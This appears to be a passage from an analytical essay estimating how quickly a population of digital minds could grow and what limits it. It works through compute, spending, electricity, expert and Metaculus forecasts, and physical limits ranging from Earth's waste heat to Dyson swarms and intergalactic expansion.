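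Emulations would take longer. If the simplest kind needs 10^18 FLOP/s, a trillion of them would need 10^30 FLOP/s, which is 17.6 years away if computing capacity grows 2.5-fold a year. Software gains would also help emulations less than they would help AIs.

### How much depends on software

If 2.5-fold annual growth continued for ten more years, spending would pass $700 trillion a year by the end of 2036, about six times the world's current output. Chips become about 30 percent more cost-effective each year, so spending would have to rise about 90 percent a year from nearly $1 trillion in 2026. The largest cloud companies have increased their spending by about 70 percent a year, according to Epoch AI.

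The economy would have to be much larger to pay for that. If automated industry immediately began doubling world output every two to three years, output would be 10 to 32 times as large after a decade. Even then, AI hardware would take between a fifth and two-thirds of it. Epoch AI concludes more generally that the growth of computing power is not sustainable "unless the world fundamentally changes soon".

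With threefold software gains, the sums are much smaller.

| Growth in computing power | Software gain per year | Years to a trillion minds | Yearly spending by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | None | 10 | $700 trillion |
| 1.7-fold | None | 17 | $105 trillion |
| 2.5-fold | 3-fold | 4.6 | $20 trillion |
| 1.7-fold | 3-fold | 5.7 | $4.6 trillion |

The slower build-out in the last row is closer to what chip packaging seems to allow. It costs less than a quarter as much per year by the end and delays the trillionth mind by only 13 months. Even if spending never rose above its 2026 level, cheaper chips and better software would bring the total to a trillion in a little over six years.

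The early dates are harder to reach than they look, because they depend almost entirely on the assumption that software will keep getting three times more efficient each year. After 4.6 years at that rate, a mind that needs 10^15 FLOP/s today would need only 7 × 10^12, which is below the bottom of Carlsmith's range for the brain. After six years it would need 1.4 × 10^12, the same as Shiller's figure for a small language model from 2023. An AI might manage with that little. But the threefold estimate describes recent progress on systems that still fall short of a person in many ways, and nobody knows how little computation a mind with a person's full range of abilities could run on.

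### The power sum

A trillion minds running at 10^15 FLOP/s each would need 500 billion H100s. At 700 watts per chip, the figure in Epoch AI's chip data, those would draw 350 terawatts. Humanity uses about 20 terawatts across all forms of energy. World electricity use averaged about 3.2 terawatts in 2024, based on the estimate in Brookings' *Global energy demands within the AI regulatory landscape* that data centers used 415 TWh that year, or about 1.5 percent of the total.

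More efficient chips would lower the total, but it is unclear by how much. Epoch AI says that leading chips have been getting roughly 40 percent more energy-efficient each year. If that continued for eleven years from the end of 2025, chips would be 40 times as efficient and the total would fall to 8.6 terawatts. But on the same page, Epoch AI also describes the trend as a doubling every 2.7 years, which is only 29 percent a year. At that rate, chips would be 17 times as efficient and the total would be 21 terawatts. The slower rate better fits the example on the page, a threefold gain from 2020 to 2024, which is about 32 percent a year.

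Both totals exceed the world's current electricity generation, even though they cover only the chips. Overhead roughly doubles the total, to between 17 and 42 terawatts.

Past gains in chip speed may also be hard to repeat. They came partly from switching from 32-bit numbers to less precise 8-bit or 4-bit ones, and Epoch AI sees little or no room to go lower.

If digital minds were as efficient as the human brain, which uses 20 watts, a trillion of them would use 20 terawatts. That is as much power as humanity uses for everything, and more than today's electricity supply could provide.

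Software gains also change this calculation. If each mind needed only 7 × 10^12 FLOP/s in mid-2031, a trillion of them would draw 0.7 to 1.1 terawatts, including cooling and other overhead. That is between a fifth and a third of current world electricity use, which is physically possible but far beyond anything now planned. In 2025, all data centers averaged 0.055 terawatts, according to the IEA. Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* also gives a higher estimate from the Energy Institute, equivalent to 0.09 terawatts, which includes cryptocurrency mining. Data-center operators had conditional agreements to buy power from 45 gigawatts of planned small nuclear reactors, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. Those reactors would supply at most about 6 percent of the power the minds would need.

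### Conditions that must hold together

The table lists what a trillion minds by mid-2031 would require, assuming 2.5-fold growth in hardware and threefold gains in software.

| Condition | What it would take | Situation in 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Computing power per mind falls by two-thirds every year, to 7 × 10^12 FLOP/s | A fixed level of performance gets about 13 times cheaper a year, but no model tested met Epoch AI's standard for an employee |
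| Chips | The stock grows 66-fold | New capacity grows 2.5-fold a year, but packaging plans suggest about 1.7-fold |
| Money | $20 trillion a year by 2031 | Nearly $1 trillion a year |
| Electricity | 0.7 to 1.1 terawatts | Less than 0.1 terawatts for all data centers |
| Share | Every AI chip runs minds | About 44 percent of OpenAI's chips ran models |
| Utilization | Chips run at peak speed | 5 to 30 percent of peak |
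| Demand | Extra copies stay worth their hosting cost | Chips are scarce and rents have risen |
| Law | No effective limits on copies, chips or data centers | No limits on copies, some local limits on data centers |

Falling short on some of these would only cause a delay. If 44 percent of the chips ran minds at an eighth of their peak speed, the population would reach a trillion about 17 months later. A halt in progress would matter more. If software stopped improving at the end of 2027 while hardware growth continued, the date would slip from mid-2031 to late 2035, and chips and power would cost far more in total.

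Cheaper chips and better software together would cut the cost of hosting a mind 3.9-fold a year, while the number of minds grew 7.5-fold. If minds did not also become more productive, the hiring rule implies that demand could keep up only if a were below about 0.68, meaning that each doubling of the population lowered the marginal product by no more than 37 percent. That is plausible for a while. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents was doubling roughly every month. But those researchers are unusual customers, and the rule would have to hold for a population thousands of times larger than today's. Shiller's forecast has a mean of only 12 billion digital minds in 2050.

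The conditions affect one another. AI that can do research would improve software and chip designs, and if it also sped up economic growth, it would help pay for the factories. Several conditions could be met at once, or fail at once if AI stopped improving. Law could become more of an obstacle as the other conditions are met, because governments have more reason to restrict copying when the population is growing quickly.

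### What experts expected in 2025

Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025. The respondents included 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 experts on AI research and policy, 20 philosophers and other academics, and 7 professional forecasters. A computer system counted as a digital mind only if it had subjective experience and a capacity for welfare at least roughly equal to a typical human's.

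Caviola and Saad told respondents to assume that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system created by 2040. They then asked how long after its creation digital minds would together match the welfare capacity of various numbers of humans.

| Combined welfare capacity equal to | Median answer | Mean, leaving out "never" |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 humans | 1 year | 12.9 years |
| 1 million humans | 2 years | 33.2 years |
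| 1 billion humans | 5 years | 89.2 years |
| 1 trillion humans | 10 years | 497.6 years |

If the medians are treated as a single path, the population grows a thousandfold in the second year, then tenfold a year until it reaches a billion, and fourfold a year after that. Growth would slow in roughly this way if digital minds first filled existing hardware and then depended on new chips and better software. These rates are approximate, because the median respondent for one threshold may not be the median respondent for the next.

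A few very long answers pull the means far above the medians. If 59 people answered 10 years and one answered 10,000, the median would be 10 and the mean about 177. Respondents could also answer that digital minds would never reach a threshold. Caviola and Saad coded "never" as 10,000 years when calculating medians, and any other very large number would have given the same result. They left these answers out of the means, which would otherwise have been higher. The median better summarizes what a typical respondent expected, but it doesn't show that a minority thought growth might stall for centuries.

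In one scenario from the written answers, companies create a million digital minds within five years without realizing it. If people then notice and decide to stop, the population might not reach a billion for hundreds of years. It could reach a billion in a couple more years if the minds have a drive to reproduce. A catastrophe could also wipe them all out.

These answers measure total welfare capacity, not the number of minds. A trillion minds with a human's capacity would meet the last threshold, but so would a billion minds with a thousand times that capacity each. Since Caviola and Saad excluded minds with much less capacity than a human, the threshold corresponds to at most about a trillion of the minds they counted. The number of simpler minds could be far higher. One respondent expected such "proto" minds to match humanity's total welfare capacity within a year or two of appearing.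 Most respondents doubted that minds with over a thousand times human capacity would contribute much in the first decade, so they probably assumed large populations.

The sample is probably skewed toward people who expect fast growth. Caviola and Saad recruited through research groups on digital minds, academic networks and AI policy organizations, and they warn that people who find digital minds plausible or important are likely to be overrepresented. On a separate question, the digital-minds researchers gave a median probability of about 50 percent that a digital mind would exist by 2040, while the seven professional forecasters gave 15 percent. The assumption respondents were required to make also skews the estimates toward fast growth because, as one respondent noted, if a machine-learning system becomes a digital mind by 2040, such minds are presumably easy to make.

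Respondents named many of the same drivers as economists do, including idle hardware, commercial demand and AI that speeds up chip production. They also suggested motives that a hiring rule leaves out, such as a wish to create large numbers of happy beings. The constraints they mentioned included capital, energy, diminishing returns and regulation. If customers wanted digital minds only inside robots, robot production would limit the number of minds. Monitoring could become too expensive as the population grew, and people might refuse to create a population whose interests outweighed their own.

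One argument in the written answers closely resembles the hardware calculation above. In this argument, a trillion minds would need 10^27 FLOP/s, and that much effective computing power, which counts software gains as if they were extra chips, may well exist when the first digital mind appears. The estimate is based on the threefold software gain combined with 4.6-fold yearly growth in the computing power used to train AI systems. The 4.6-fold rate is too high for this purpose, because the computing power used for training can grow faster than the world's stock of chips for a while by taking a larger share of it.

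### A much lower forecast

On the public forecasting website Metaculus, 35 forecasters gave a median of about 375,000 digital people in response to *Five years after AGI, if there are digital people* (2024). The forecast dates from 2025, before the advances of 2026. The forecast for a companion question, *Five years after AGI, what will be the biological human population?* (2024), was 8.89 billion, or about 24,000 humans for every digital person.

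The survey's median after five years was equivalent to a billion humans, about 2,700 times as many. Part of the gap arises because the survey counts five years from the first digital mind, whereas Metaculus counts from AGI. In the survey, 89 percent of respondents thought digital minds were unlikely to arrive before AGI. If the first one appeared four years after AGI, the Metaculus count would cover only the first year of digital minds, for which the survey's median is equivalent to 1,000 humans.

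The two groups may also have been imagining different kinds of minds. Many forecasters may take "digital people" to mean emulations, since the term suggests minds much like human persons. On a related question by will_aldred (2024), Metaculus forecasters put the chance of human mind uploading within five years of AGI at 1 percent. This suggests that forecasters who pictured emulations would expect the technology to be very new, though it does not directly lower the population forecast, because the population question assumes that digital people exist.

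Hardware requirements make this difference larger. 375,000 emulations running at 10^18 FLOP/s each would need nearly four times the peak computing power of all the AI chips sold by the end of 2026. The same number of AI minds running at 10^15 FLOP/s each would need less than half a percent of that computing power.

Metaculus forecasters also disagreed widely around the median. The middle half of the forecast runs from 659 digital people to 377 million, a more than 500,000-fold range, and its upper end is within a factor of three of the survey's billion. Forecasters gave a 3.2 percent chance to more than 10^16 digital people, ten thousand times the trillion that would already strain the world's chips and power.

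## Physical upper limits on Earth, in the solar system and beyond

Some Metaculus forecasters allowed for more than 10^16 digital people. At 20 watts each, the power a human brain uses, they would need 2 × 10^17 watts, more than all the sunlight Earth absorbs. A population that large would require more efficient computers or have to run beyond Earth, and physics limits both how efficient computers can be and how many minds could run elsewhere.

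### Energy, heat and the speed of light

A computer that erases one bit of information must give off at least this much heat:

E = k × T × ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin) and T is the temperature in kelvins. This minimum, called the Landauer limit, is about 3 × 10^-21 joules per bit at room temperature. Lloyd (2000), in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, explains that erasing a bit produces heat because its information has to go somewhere, and if it does not move to another part of the computer, it ends up in the random motion of molecules.

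An H100 uses about 3.5 × 10^-13 joules per FLOP. If each FLOP erases 1,000 bits, which is only a rough guess, this is about 120,000 times the physical minimum. If efficiency improved by 29 to 40 percent a year, chips would reach that minimum in 35 to 46 years. A mind that needs 10^15 FLOP/s could then run on 3 milliwatts, about 7,000 times less than the 20 watts a human brain uses. Twenty watts is still a useful benchmark because brains already achieve it.

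The Landauer limit applies only to operations that lose information. An AND operation loses information because an output of 0 could come from three different pairs of inputs, while a NOT operation loses none because its input can be worked out from its output. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that a computer can do any calculation in reversible steps. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković, 2017) describes one method, in which the computer keeps all its intermediate results, copies out the answer, and then runs the calculation backwards to restore its memory. This takes extra time and memory, and correcting errors still erases bits. If a reversible computer made one error per million operations, and correcting each error erased one bit, its minimum energy use would be a millionth of that of a computer that erased a bit in every operation.

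A computer in space also has to radiate its heat away, and the power it radiates is proportional to its surface area and to the fourth power of its temperature. Halving the temperature halves the Landauer limit, but the computer then needs 16 times as much surface to radiate the same power.

The speed of light limits how closely minds can work together when they are far apart. A signal takes more than 16 minutes to cross a group of computers as wide as Earth's orbit. For a mind running at 1,000 times human speed, that would feel like more than 11 days.

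Lloyd also calculated the maximum speed that quantum mechanics allows a computer. A system with energy E can perform at most 2E ÷ πħ operations per second, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. If all the mass of a one-kilogram computer became usable energy, the computer could perform 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second. Nobody could build such a computer, because when using all its memory it would be a plasma at nearly a billion degrees, which Lloyd compares to a thermonuclear explosion. Even if fewer than one in ten billion operations went wrong, correcting the errors would require 4 × 10^26 watts, slightly more than the sun's output, to flow through one liter.

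Lloyd estimates that a kilogram of ordinary matter storing one bit on each atomic nucleus could perform about 10^40 operations per second. If each operation erased a bit at room temperature, that kilogram would give off 3 × 10^19 watts of heat, over 200 times the power Earth absorbs from sunlight. A computer would run short of energy and cooling long before it reached the quantum speed limit, unless nearly all of its operations were reversible.

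### How many minds Earth could support

Earth absorbs about 1.2 × 10^17 watts of sunlight. If computers used all of it, with no losses and nothing left for plants, animals or people, they could run 6 × 10^15 minds at 20 watts each.

Waste heat sets a much lower ceiling if the planet is to stay habitable. Nearly all the energy a computer uses ends up as heat, and nuclear and fossil power release heat that would otherwise have stayed locked up in fuel. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, balance the heat Earth receives against the heat it radiates:

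warming ÷ 288 K = (1 + Q ÷ 238)^(1/4) − 1

Earth absorbs 238 watts of sunlight per square meter and has an average temperature of 288 K. Humanity's current energy use adds 0.04 watts of heat per square meter, enough to warm the planet by about 0.01 K. A trillion 20-watt minds would add the same amount of heat again.

Solar power adds less heat, because Earth already absorbs about 70 percent of the sunlight that reaches it. Perfectly black panels would add only the 30 percent that Earth now reflects. The table shows how many 20-watt minds would cause a given amount of warming if power plants and panels wasted no energy.

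| Warming | Minds on nuclear or fossil power | Minds on solar power |
|---|---|---|
| 1 K | 85 trillion | 280 trillion |
| 6 K | 520 trillion | 1,700 trillion |
| 42 K | 4,400 trillion | Not enough sunlight |

Balbi and Lingam chose 6 K because rapid warming of that size might make global biodiversity collapse. At 42 K of warming, Earth could start to lose its oceans. Real equipment would support fewer minds. A power plant that turned a third of its heat into electricity could support only a third as many, and solar panels with 20 percent efficiency only a fifth as many. With such equipment, 1 K of warming would allow roughly 30 to 60 trillion minds.

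The formula probably underestimates warming because it leaves out changes in the atmosphere. For the United States and western Europe in 2100, it gives 0.36 K, while detailed simulations gave 0.44 to 0.54 K.

Even 85 trillion minds is only six or seven doublings beyond a trillion. AI data centers used an average of about 18 gigawatts in 2025. If their power use kept growing 25 percent a year, they would reach the 1 K ceiling for nuclear or fossil power in about 50 years. More efficient minds would allow a larger population within the same power limit. At 3 milliwatts each, nearly 6 × 10^17 minds could run within 1 K of warming.

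### Collecting all the sun's light

The sun emits 3.8 × 10^26 watts, about three billion times what Earth absorbs. At 20 watts per mind, that is enough for 2 × 10^25 minds. This assumes that collectors catch all the light and that every watt reaches a computer. If only a third of the energy reached the computers, the total would be 6 × 10^24 minds.

The usual proposal for catching so much light is a Dyson swarm, a vast number of separate collectors orbiting the sun, named after the physicist Freeman Dyson. Humanity has barely started building one. In *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors*, Wright (2023) estimates that all the solar panels in Earth orbit have a total area of very roughly 0.1 square kilometers, enough to block about 10^-19 of the sun's light.

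Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, propose dismantling Mercury for material. Half of its mass would become mirrors, averaging half a millimeter thick, that reflect sunlight to power stations. The mirrors would also power further mining, so their number would grow exponentially. Armstrong and Sandberg start with one square kilometer of panels on Mercury and assume that a third of the collected energy is usable, that a tenth of the usable energy goes into launching material, and that turning rock into working collectors takes five years. They calculate that dismantling the planet would take 31 years.

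That requires about 55 doublings, or one every seven months. Each five-year round of mining and construction would enlarge the swarm nearly 500-fold. Armstrong and Sandberg check that there would be enough energy for this, but they do not model how fast the mining machines and factories could multiply. The estimates for automated industry on Earth suggest a slower pace. At one doubling every two years, building the swarm would take 110 years.

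A partial swarm needs much less material. *Retaining Earth's Habitability Beyond the Life of the Sun* (2026) estimates that collecting 1 percent of the sun's output would take 0.7 percent of Mercury's mass. That much power could run 2 × 10^23 minds at 20 watts each.

The computers need material too. If half of Mercury became mirrors and the other half became computers, each of the 2 × 10^25 minds would get about 9 grams of hardware. Giving each mind a computer as heavy as a human brain would take four or five times the mass of Earth. Matter could therefore limit the population before sunlight does, unless the computers are very light or their builders also take apart larger planets.

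At Earth's distance from the sun, a complete swarm would have to run at about 120°C to radiate away all its heat. To run at room temperature, it would have to be nearly twice as far out. Colder computers can do more with each joule, but Wright shows that the benefit is small compared with the extra material needed. Far from the sun, the number of operations per second grows with the square root of the swarm's radius, while the swarm's area grows with the square of the radius, so doubling the computation takes 16 times the area. Nested shells, in which each outer layer reuses heat from the one inside it, bring little or no advantage.

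*Dyson Spheres* (2020) estimates that a Dyson swarm computing at the Landauer limit could perform about 10^47 logical operations per second. If a mind needs 10^18 bit erasures per second, as in the 3-milliwatt example, the swarm could run 10^29 minds. If half of Mercury were turned into computers, each mind would get less than 2 milligrams of hardware, so matter would be a tighter limit than energy.

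### Keeping the swarm from destroying itself

*Ground to Dust* (Lacki 2025) calculates that in a complete, unguided swarm with random orbits at Earth's distance from the sun, a typical collector would hit another within about two months. Each collision could scatter hundreds of fragments at high speed, and once these started hitting other collectors, the whole swarm could break up within days. The time before a typical collector's first collision is inversely proportional to the share of the sun that the swarm covers, so it would be about 16 years for a swarm covering 1 percent.

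*Stellar engines and Dyson bubbles can be stable* (2026) finds arrangements of orbiting reflectors that are stable without steering, and suggests stacking their orbits in parallel planes to reduce collisions. But Lacki expects the gravity of planets to make even carefully separated orbits cross within millions of years. A population living in the swarm could correct its orbits, so collisions are mainly a risk if maintenance stops. The 2 × 10^25 minds would therefore always depend on that maintenance.

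### Other stars and galaxies

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated how many minds the Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, could support:

10^13 stars × 10^42 operations per second per star ÷ 10^17 operations per second per mind = 10^38 minds

Bostrom's numbers imply 10^25 minds per star, close to the solar ceiling above. Across 10^13 stars, that is 10^38 minds, or 10^38 lives per century if each mind lives for a century. For biological humans, he assumed 10^10 people per star, which gives 10^23 people in total.

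Bostrom's later book *Superintelligence* (2014) gives a much larger number. According to *Superintelligence 8*, an online guide to part of the book, the matter and energy that humanity might eventually reach could support at least 10^85 operations, equivalent to 10^58 emulated human lives. The earlier total is a population in one supercluster, whereas this one counts all the lives there could ever be in a much larger region. The table shows one set of round numbers that leads to 10^58.

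| | *Astronomical Waste* | *Superintelligence* |
|---|---|---|
| Stars | 10^13 | 10^20 |
| Operations per second per star | 10^42 | 10^47 |
| Period | One century | 10^18 seconds (30 billion years) |
| Operations per life | 3 × 10^26 | 10^27 |
| Lives | 10^38 | 10^58 |

The increase from 10^42 to 10^47 operations per star comes from assuming that computers run at the Landauer limit. This assumption makes the larger total less certain, because one operation in a brain emulation would probably erase many bits. If each operation erased 1,000 bits, the total would fall to 10^55 lives.

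The number of reachable stars depends on how fast spacecraft can travel. The expansion of the universe is accelerating, and sufficiently distant galaxies recede too quickly for anything leaving today to reach them, even at the speed of light. *A Map of the Universe* puts this limit at a redshift of 1.69 (redshift measures how much cosmic expansion has stretched a galaxy's light).

Armstrong and Sandberg calculated how many galaxies slower probes could reach. The last column of the table assumes 3 × 10^11 stars per galaxy, each as bright as the sun, and 20 watts per mind. Most stars are dimmer than the sun, so the populations in that column are probably too high.

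| Speed, as a share of light speed | Greatest distance, in light-years | Galaxies within reach | Minds at one time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | 116 million | 7 × 10^44 |
| 80% | 7.6 billion | 762 million | 4 × 10^45 |
| 99% | 13 billion | 4.1 billion | 2 × 10^46 |

"Eternity in Six Hours" describes a plan to aim a probe directly at every reachable galaxy, with spares in case some hit dust. Each probe would carry a machine that can build copies of itself from local material. If the machine weighed 30 grams, launching all the probes would take at most six hours of the sun's energy output. If it weighed 500 tons, like a self-copying probe designed in 1980, the launches would take up to 11,400 years of that output. The 30-gram figure is speculative, based partly on an acorn's ability to grow into a tree that makes more acorns. But even 11,400 years is short compared with a journey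 of billions of years.

Bostrom used his totals to compare the loss from delaying expansion with the risk of never expanding. He argues that, because galaxies last for billions of years, lowering the risk of existential catastrophe by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. The number of lives there could eventually be therefore depends very little on whether a population doubles every month or every decade.

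### Why doubling has to end

Each ceiling is many times higher than the one before, but a population growing exponentially would get from one to the next quickly. The table starts from 10^10 minds, slightly more than today's human population, and assumes 20 watts per mind.

| Limit | Minds | Doublings from 10^10 |
|---|---|---|
| Earth, 1 K of warming from nuclear or fossil power | 8.5 × 10^13 | 13 |
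| Earth, all absorbed sunlight | 6 × 10^15 | 19 |
| The sun's whole output | 2 × 10^25 | 51 |
| Virgo Supercluster | 2 × 10^38 | 94 |
| All galaxies within reach at 99% of light speed | 2 × 10^46 | 121 |

Going from 10^10 to 10^25 minds takes only 50 doublings. That is about four years if the population doubles every month, 67 years if it doubles every 16 months, and 1,000 years if it doubles every 20 years, as the world economy does today. More efficient computers would not prolong this growth for long, because cutting the power per mind from 20 watts to 3 milliwatts allows only 13 more doublings.

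Even if a single atom could run a mind, a population that kept doubling would soon run out of atoms. Center on Long-Term Risk's *The future of growth* quotes Hanson's estimate that the solar system has about 10^57 atoms. A population of 10^10 minds would reach that number after 156 doublings.

Once a population uses everything in the solar system, it can grow only by spreading to other stars. If it spreads in all directions at the speed of light, after t years it occupies a sphere with a radius of t light-years, and

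volume = (4/3) × π × t³

growth rate = 3 ÷ t

The volume grows by 3 percent a year after a century, 0.3 percent after 1,000 years and 0.0003 percent after a million. It doubles each time the elapsed time increases by 26 percent, so a doubling that starts in year 1,000 takes 260 years, and one that starts in year 1,000,000 takes 260,000 years.

There are about four stars per 1,000 cubic light-years near the sun. A population expanding at light speed would reach about 17,000 stars in its first century, enough for 14 doublings. The second century would allow only three more, and the next three would take 200 years. Real growth would be slower because spacecraft cannot quite reach light speed, each new swarm takes time to build, and much of space is nearly empty.

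Eventually even this growth would end, because the accelerating expansion of the universe carries groups of galaxies away from each other. *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* (2022) shows that sufficiently distant colonies could never send a message home. If the inhabitants of the home galaxy later agreed to limit copying, they would have no way to tell those colonies.

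### Income when growth slows

In the Malthusian model described earlier, income settles at subsistence × e^(pace ÷ r), where pace is the rate at which the economy can absorb more minds and r is how strongly population growth responds to income. If technology has stopped improving and the population expands at light speed, the pace is 3 ÷ t, where t is the time since the expansion began.

After 1,000 years of expansion, the pace is 0.003 per year. With r at 2, the slowest copying speed in the earlier example, income settles 0.15 percent above subsistence. With r at 0.02, the value used earlier for pre-industrial humans, it settles 16 percent above. After a million years, even the slower population's income would be within 0.02 percent of subsistence. Copying brings a population close to subsistence sooner, but ordinary reproduction would eventually do the same.

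Income could stay higher if technology kept improving, but Hanson doubts that technology can improve forever. In a passage that Econlib quotes, he predicts that people will "eventually learn everything worth knowing about how to arrange atoms". Income per mind could then rise only if the supply of atoms and energy grew faster than the population.

A population that limited its own numbers could remain very rich. If a trillion minds shared the sun's output equally, each would have 380 terawatts, about 19 times as much power as all of humanity uses today. If 2 × 10^25 minds shared it, each would have 20 watts. Physics limits the total energy, but the population can choose between more minds and richer ones if it can enforce that choice in every lineage, including on the minds that would rather keep copying themselves.

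### Waiting for a colder universe

Sandberg and colleagues suggest that an advanced civilization might delay most of its computation for over a trillion years. The Landauer limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, is proportional to temperature. The background radiation in space, now at about 3 K, cools as the universe expands and should reach its final temperature of roughly 3 × 10^-30 K in about 1.4 trillion years. In principle, each joule could then erase 10^30 times as many bits as it can now, and the mass of Earth alone could power more computation than burning the observable universe could today.

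Sandberg and colleagues suggest that alien civilizations may have claimed their territory long ago and be waiting for the universe to cool, which could explain why astronomers don't see them. They call this aestivation, the word for an animal's sleep through a hot summer.

At the final temperature, about 100 quadrillion years would pass between bit erasures. Sandberg and colleagues consider it more realistic to compute at 10^-8 K, which the background would reach in about 270 billion years. Each joule would then allow about 300 million times as much computation as today, instead of 10^30 times. If a civilization could convert the ordinary matter of a supercluster into energy, it could perform 10^93 erasures, using about 10^10 watts for 6 × 10^44 years.

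Waiting would increase the number of lives over all time, but not the number of minds alive at once. At 10^-8 K, 10^10 watts is enough for about 10^41 bit erasures per second. If a mind needs 10^17 operations per second and each operation erases one bit, that supports 10^24 minds in the whole supercluster, fewer than the number of 20-watt minds the sun could power today. Over 6 × 10^44 years, though, this would add up to about 6 × 10^66 lives of a century each.

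Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, argue that there is no reason to wait for the universe to cool before computing. Sandberg and colleagues assume that a computer has to send its waste heat into the background radiation, but the universe is full of matter that has not reached equilibrium and can absorb the disorder that computers produce. For example, an engine running between a hot object and a cold one can power bit erasures until their temperatures are equal. The number of erasures depends on how far the objects are from equilibrium, not on the temperature of space, so they can power as many today as in a trillion years.

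Waiting would help only after a civilization had taken control of all the matter it could reach and used up every such difference. Until then, Bennett and colleagues see a reason to expand sooner, because matter the civilization does not control keeps moving toward equilibrium on its own. They caution that their simple model of the background radiation may fail in the very distant future, which would undermine both arguments.

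The rebuttal is convincing about the present universe, and Sandberg confirmed that it summarizes the original argument fairly. But Bennett and colleagues accept that a civilization gives up some later computation if it sends heat into the background radiation while space is still relatively warm. A Dyson swarm would do this constantly, although the sun sends its light into space whether or not anyone uses it first.
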